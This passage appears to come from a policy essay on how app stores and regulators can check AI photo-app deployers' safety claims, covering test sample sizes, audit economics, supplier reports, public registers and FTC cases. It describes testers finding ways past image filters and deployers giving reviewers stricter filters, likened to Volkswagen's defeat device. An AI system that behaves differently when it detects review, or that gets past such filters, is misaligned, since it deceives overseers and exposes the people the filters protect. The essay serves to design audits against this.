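That number rightly looks much worse than "robust", because someone who makes 25 independent attempts against a 4% failure rate has a 64% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture. A store might reasonably reject the app after reading its honest claim. Clymer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring how long testers take to get past the safeguards, since people who want a forbidden result seldom stop at one attempt.

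Their argument also depends on conditions that a gatekeeper could ask any deployer about. Were the safeguards in the test no stronger than the ones customers get? Were the testers at least as capable and motivated as the people the safeguards have to stop? Did the test requests resemble the ones those people would make? A deployer that can't answer these questions probably hasn't tested its product well enough to make the claim.

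### How many tries a test needs

If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Grok failed 67% of the time in Reuters' second round. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in five attempts is 0.33⁵, or about 0.4%. Apple could therefore have detected a failure rate that high in ten minutes.

The same five tries say almost nothing about a filter that fails occasionally.

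| True failure rate | Chance that 5 tries find nothing | 30 tries | 300 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.4% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 10% | 59% | 4% | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 95% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 97% | 74% |

A few tests can reveal that a safeguard is missing, but they can't establish that it rarely fails. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A tester who sees no failures in *n* tries can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so 30 tries without a failure still allow a rate near 10%.

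The store also has to decide what to do after a single failure. If it rejects every app that fails once in 30 tries, it will turn away 26% of apps whose filters fail only 1% of the time. If it rejects apps only after a second failure, it will turn away just 4% of those apps but admit 18% of apps whose filters fail 10% of the time. A better rule is to run 100 more tries only when an app fails once, so most apps would never need the longer test. If the store allows up to four failures in the extra 100 tries, it will reject about 0.3% of the apps with a 1% failure rate that reach this stage and admit about 2% of those with a 10% failure rate.

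This arithmetic assumes that each try is independent of the others, but a tired employee's tries rarely are. Suppose people have ten equally common ways of asking for a forbidden edit, such as naming a garment, describing a beach scene or tapping a template. The filter blocks nine of them and always fails on the tenth, so its overall failure rate is 10%. Thirty tries that each use a randomly chosen way would miss the failure 4% of the time. If the tester picks one way at random and rewords it 30 times, the test would miss the failure 90% of the time, the same as a single try. Six tries in each of five ways would miss it half the time, and three tries in each of the ten would always find it.

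A short test should therefore vary the method, the photograph, the language and the type of account before it repeats anything. Repeating an identical request has some use, because image models' outputs vary by chance, but it won't reveal a way past the safeguards that the tester hasn't thought of. Such ways nearly always exist; UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. It also says that, of two models released six months apart, one had safeguards that took experts 40 times as much effort to get past as the other's. Thirty simple requests might all fail against both models, leaving the store unable to tell which has stronger safeguards.

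In many countries, the store's testers would commit a crime if they produced sexual images of children, even to check a filter, so the store would need other evidence for that part of a claim. It could test related edits on images of consenting adults and ask the model supplier what it does to block sexual images of children.

### Products that behave differently under review

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product designed to perform better in tests than in use. In September 2015, US regulators announced that the cars' software could recognise an official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide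 had the software.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The official laboratories could not have found it by repeating their own test, because every repeat would have triggered the same behaviour.

An AI deployer could do this far more easily than a carmaker. The photo app's maker could apply its strictest filter to the reviewer's account, to the store's internet addresses, or to everyone until the review ends. The code for this would be on its server, so the reviewer's app would be identical to the one customers use. A deployer could also give the reviewer an unrepresentative product without meaning to, for example by filtering new accounts more strictly or releasing a new model country by country.

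Unannounced tests of the live product make this harder. The store's testers can open accounts as customers do, pay with ordinary cards, connect from homes in several countries and start on a random date after approval. Google repeatedly tests listed apps, but this helps only to the extent that deployers can't recognise the testers.

The reviewer's account is still useful for comparison. Suppose 30 tries through it produce no forbidden pictures, while the same 30 tries through ordinary accounts produce nine. If the server treated both kinds of account the same way, all nine would come from the ordinary accounts only about one time in 1,000. The store would have good reason to ask what the deployer's server does differently for the reviewer.

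Testers can give themselves away, because an account that uploads the same stock photograph as last month and makes 30 forbidden requests in an hour doesn't look like a normal customer. The deployer may also ban the account, which interrupts the test but is a real safeguard. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing bans separately. Their testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to regain access. A store could do a rough version of this by recording each ban and timing how long an employee takes to open a new account.

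### How often to recheck

A store that can't retest every app can still make false claims unprofitable. Let *G* be what a deployer gains from a false claim, *F* the penalty if the store catches it, *a* the share of apps that the store audits and *d* the chance that an audit detects a false claim. A deployer that gets caught also loses the gain. On average, then, lying earns:

(1 − *ad*)*G* − *adF*

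This is negative when *a* is greater than *G*/(*d*(*G* + *F*)). With a gain of $10,000, a penalty of $90,000 and a detection rate of 0.9, the store has to audit a little over 11% of apps. If it lists 1,000 photo apps and each audit costs $70, it spends about $7,800 a year, or $8 per listed app. A 30-try test that treats any failure as detection reaches the 0.9 rate only for filters that fail at least 7% of the time. To deter false claims about filters that fail less often, the store would need longer tests or more of them.

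The required audit rate rises quickly as the penalty shrinks.

| Penalty the deployer really bears | Share of apps the store must audit |
|---|---|
| $90,000 | 11% |
| $30,000 | 28% |
| $10,000 | 56% |
| $1,000 | No share is enough |

With a $1,000 penalty, lying is profitable on average even if the store audits every app, because one false claim in ten gets through and earns $10,000. If the store lets caught deployers keep what they have already earned, no audit rate is enough to deter lying even with a $10,000 penalty. With a $90,000 penalty, letting them keep their earnings raises the required audit rate from 11% of apps to 12%.

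A penalty shrinks if the deployer can return under a new name. Suppose the $90,000 is the value of the account the store closes, and four in five caught deployers open another. The average penalty falls to $18,000, and the necessary audit rate rises to 40%. If every caught deployer can come back for a $100 registration fee, audits alone won't deter anyone.

The store can prevent this by requiring a bond up front or, for developers who can't afford one, holding back several months of earnings. Checking the identity of the people behind a company also helps, though a determined developer can get a relative to sign up instead. Aquino says Google already blocks apps suspended over such content from earning money or advertising across its platforms, which raises the penalty as long as Google recognises the developer next time.

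Heavy penalties also make the store's mistakes more expensive. If 5% of audits of honest deployers wrongly report a false claim, an 11% audit rate and a $90,000 penalty cost each honest deployer an average of about $500 a year. Most would pay nothing, but the few who were wrongly penalized might go out of business. The store should have a second tester confirm a failure before it takes a bond, and it should let the deployer see the evidence.

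If the store rechecked apps only after an update, it would miss changes that deployers make on their own servers. It could instead recheck a random 1% of apps each month, which would give each app about an 11% chance of at least one recheck in a year. It could also make extra draws from apps that have just changed their model. The draw has to be random, as the choice of auditors was in Gujarat's reformed system, so that nobody can prepare for it.

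### What the model supplier can confirm

The model supplier can see the photo app's filter setting, but the store can't. As a condition of listing, the store could require the deployer to let the supplier report the loosest setting the app used in the past month. Building the reporting tool might cost a supplier $30,000, or $10 per app if 3,000 apps use it. The store's software could then read the reports automatically.

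This would catch both deployers that turned the filter down and deployers that never looked at the setting. For example, a monthly report might have alerted the maker of Uncensored AI before outside researchers did.

The confirmation has to be about this app. A supplier's general statement that its model has strong safeguards is nearly useless, because the same model can come with different safeguards on different platforms and for different classes of customer. For this reason, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major way they offer a model. The photo store would need the supplier to name the deployer's account, the platform, the model version and the setting.

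Even a precise report from the supplier can miss some requests, because the app may send ordinary ones to the supplier and difficult ones to an openly available model on its own server. The store can check for this by asking the supplier how many pictures it made for the app and comparing that with the app's usage, although deployers may not want to share either figure. The supplier also earns money from the deployer and might be slow to report a good customer. It has less to gain from one photo app than the deployer does, so its report is better evidence than the deployer's, but the store is still relying on an untested claim until it tests the product.

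### Letting outsiders challenge the claims

The store's testers will miss things that a suspicious customer or a specialist would spot. A public register would let these people compare what a deployer promised with what its product does. Each entry would contain a claim like the rewritten one above, the version it covers, the date of the last test and an expiry date. Writing an entry should take the deployer about an hour if it has already done the testing. If one app in 20 is challenged each year and the store spends two hours on each challenge, the store would pay an average of $5 per app a year.

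Anyone who disputes an entry would send the store the steps they followed, and the store would repeat them. If the store confirms the problem, the entry would show it until the deployer fixes it. Unlike Apple's private warnings to xAI, a register would inform customers and other developers. A government buyer or another store could also reuse the results.

UK AISI likewise sees value in sharing a developer's evidence and reasoning about a safeguard with outsiders for criticism, and in publishing versions that may leave out some details. Leaving details out matters because a full list of requests that got past the filter would help the people the filter is meant to stop. The register could give the number and general type of successful requests and keep their wording private.

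A register does little if nobody has a reason to read it. The women whose photographs people upload to an undressing app are unlikely to look up its entry, and a competitor may have the time but also a motive to exaggerate. The store could pay for useful challenges. Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary developer whose safeguards include paying people who report ways around its filters and buying such methods on black markets when they are cheap enough for a novice to afford.

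The reward must be larger when false claims are rarer. If 28% of "yes" answers are false, as in the photo store example, and an hour's test catches nine in ten of them, a researcher finds one false claim in about four tests. At $70 a test, the reward has to exceed about $280 to cover the cost of testing. If only 2% of claims are false, it has to exceed about $3,900. Rewards therefore work well in a market with many false claims, but random checks become cheaper once false claims are rare. Researchers will also prefer to test famous apps because a discovery there brings publicity, so the store might pay more for failures in apps that nobody has tested.

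Researchers need some protection before they will do this. Many services' terms forbid attempts to bypass the filters, so the deployer can ban an honest tester or threaten to sue. A store could require every deployer it lists to promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith, use pictures of consenting adults or invented faces, and report what they find privately first. The promise wouldn't bind the model supplier, which might suspend the researcher's account, and it couldn't make an illegal picture legal.

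Google has part of such a system. According to Aquino, its Priority Flagger Program works with specialist organisations to identify apps that produce intimate images without consent. Those partners probably send better reports than the general public would. But the Tech Transparency Project found dozens of undressing apps by using ordinary search terms, so a store that accepted reports only from chosen partners would miss some useful evidence.

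### Penalties from the Federal Trade Commission

If every check misses a false claim, a regulator may still punish the deployer for it. In the United States, that regulator is often the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive their customers. Several of its recent cases concern claims about AI that a simple test could have disproved.

Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. Independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53%, according to the FTC, which alleged that the company had trained or tuned the underlying model to work only on academic writing. A customer could have discovered the gap by testing the tool on 20 texts of known origin. A tool that is right 53% of the time would make at least four mistakes on that test more than 99% of the time, while a tool that is right 98% of the time would do so less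 than once in 1,000 tests.

Workado paid no monetary penalty, the law firm Benesch notes, but it had to tell customers about the case and send the FTC compliance reports for four years. The FTC's final order also forbids it to make claims about how well its detector works unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. A gatekeeper could adopt the same rule at no cost by asking each deployer for evidence that already existed on the day it made its safety claim.

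In this calculation, the threat of an audit deters almost nobody from a first offence that carries no fine, since the deployer loses at most its gain, and often less. Once a company is under a final order, however, each violation can cost it up to $53,088. At that maximum penalty, an audit rate of about 18% would make a false claim that gains $10,000 unprofitable.

The case against Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, concerned safety more directly. The FTC alleged in 2024 that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners. According to the complaint, one reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and about half of its alarms were then false. The proposed settlement, which came two years after the stabbing,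 let certain schools cancel their contracts. Schools would have learned more by spending a few days carrying sample knives and laptops through a scanner before they signed.

The regulator does sometimes get money. In 2026 the FTC required Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms to pay $930,000 over an AI service that supposedly chose advertisements by listening to conversations near people's devices. The firms also claimed that people had agreed to this. The orders became final in August (FTC, 2026). If the firms hadn't settled, the FTC would have needed a final order in one proceeding and then a second case in federal court to get any money, according to DLA Piper (2026).

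Air AI's settlement the same year shows how little of a large penalty may be collectable. The company and its owners accepted an $18 million judgment over allegedly deceptive claims about earnings and refunds, but CFO Dive reports that they will pay $50,000 because they can't afford the rest. The settlement also bans both the company and its owners from selling business opportunities, so the owners can't lawfully start again under another name. An app store could likewise ban a company's owners along with the company.

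In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), which relies on an unnamed source. The agency hasn't announced any finding against either company, but it can compel them to hand over records that an app store or a customer could only request.

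The FTC's present policy also gives deployers a reason to be vague. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, says that the agency now brings fewer cases over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. A deployer that makes no specific promise is therefore at less legal risk than one that gives a wrong number. A gatekeeper can remove that advantage by refusing to list a product until the deployer publishes a specific claim, which the FTC could later compare with the test results.
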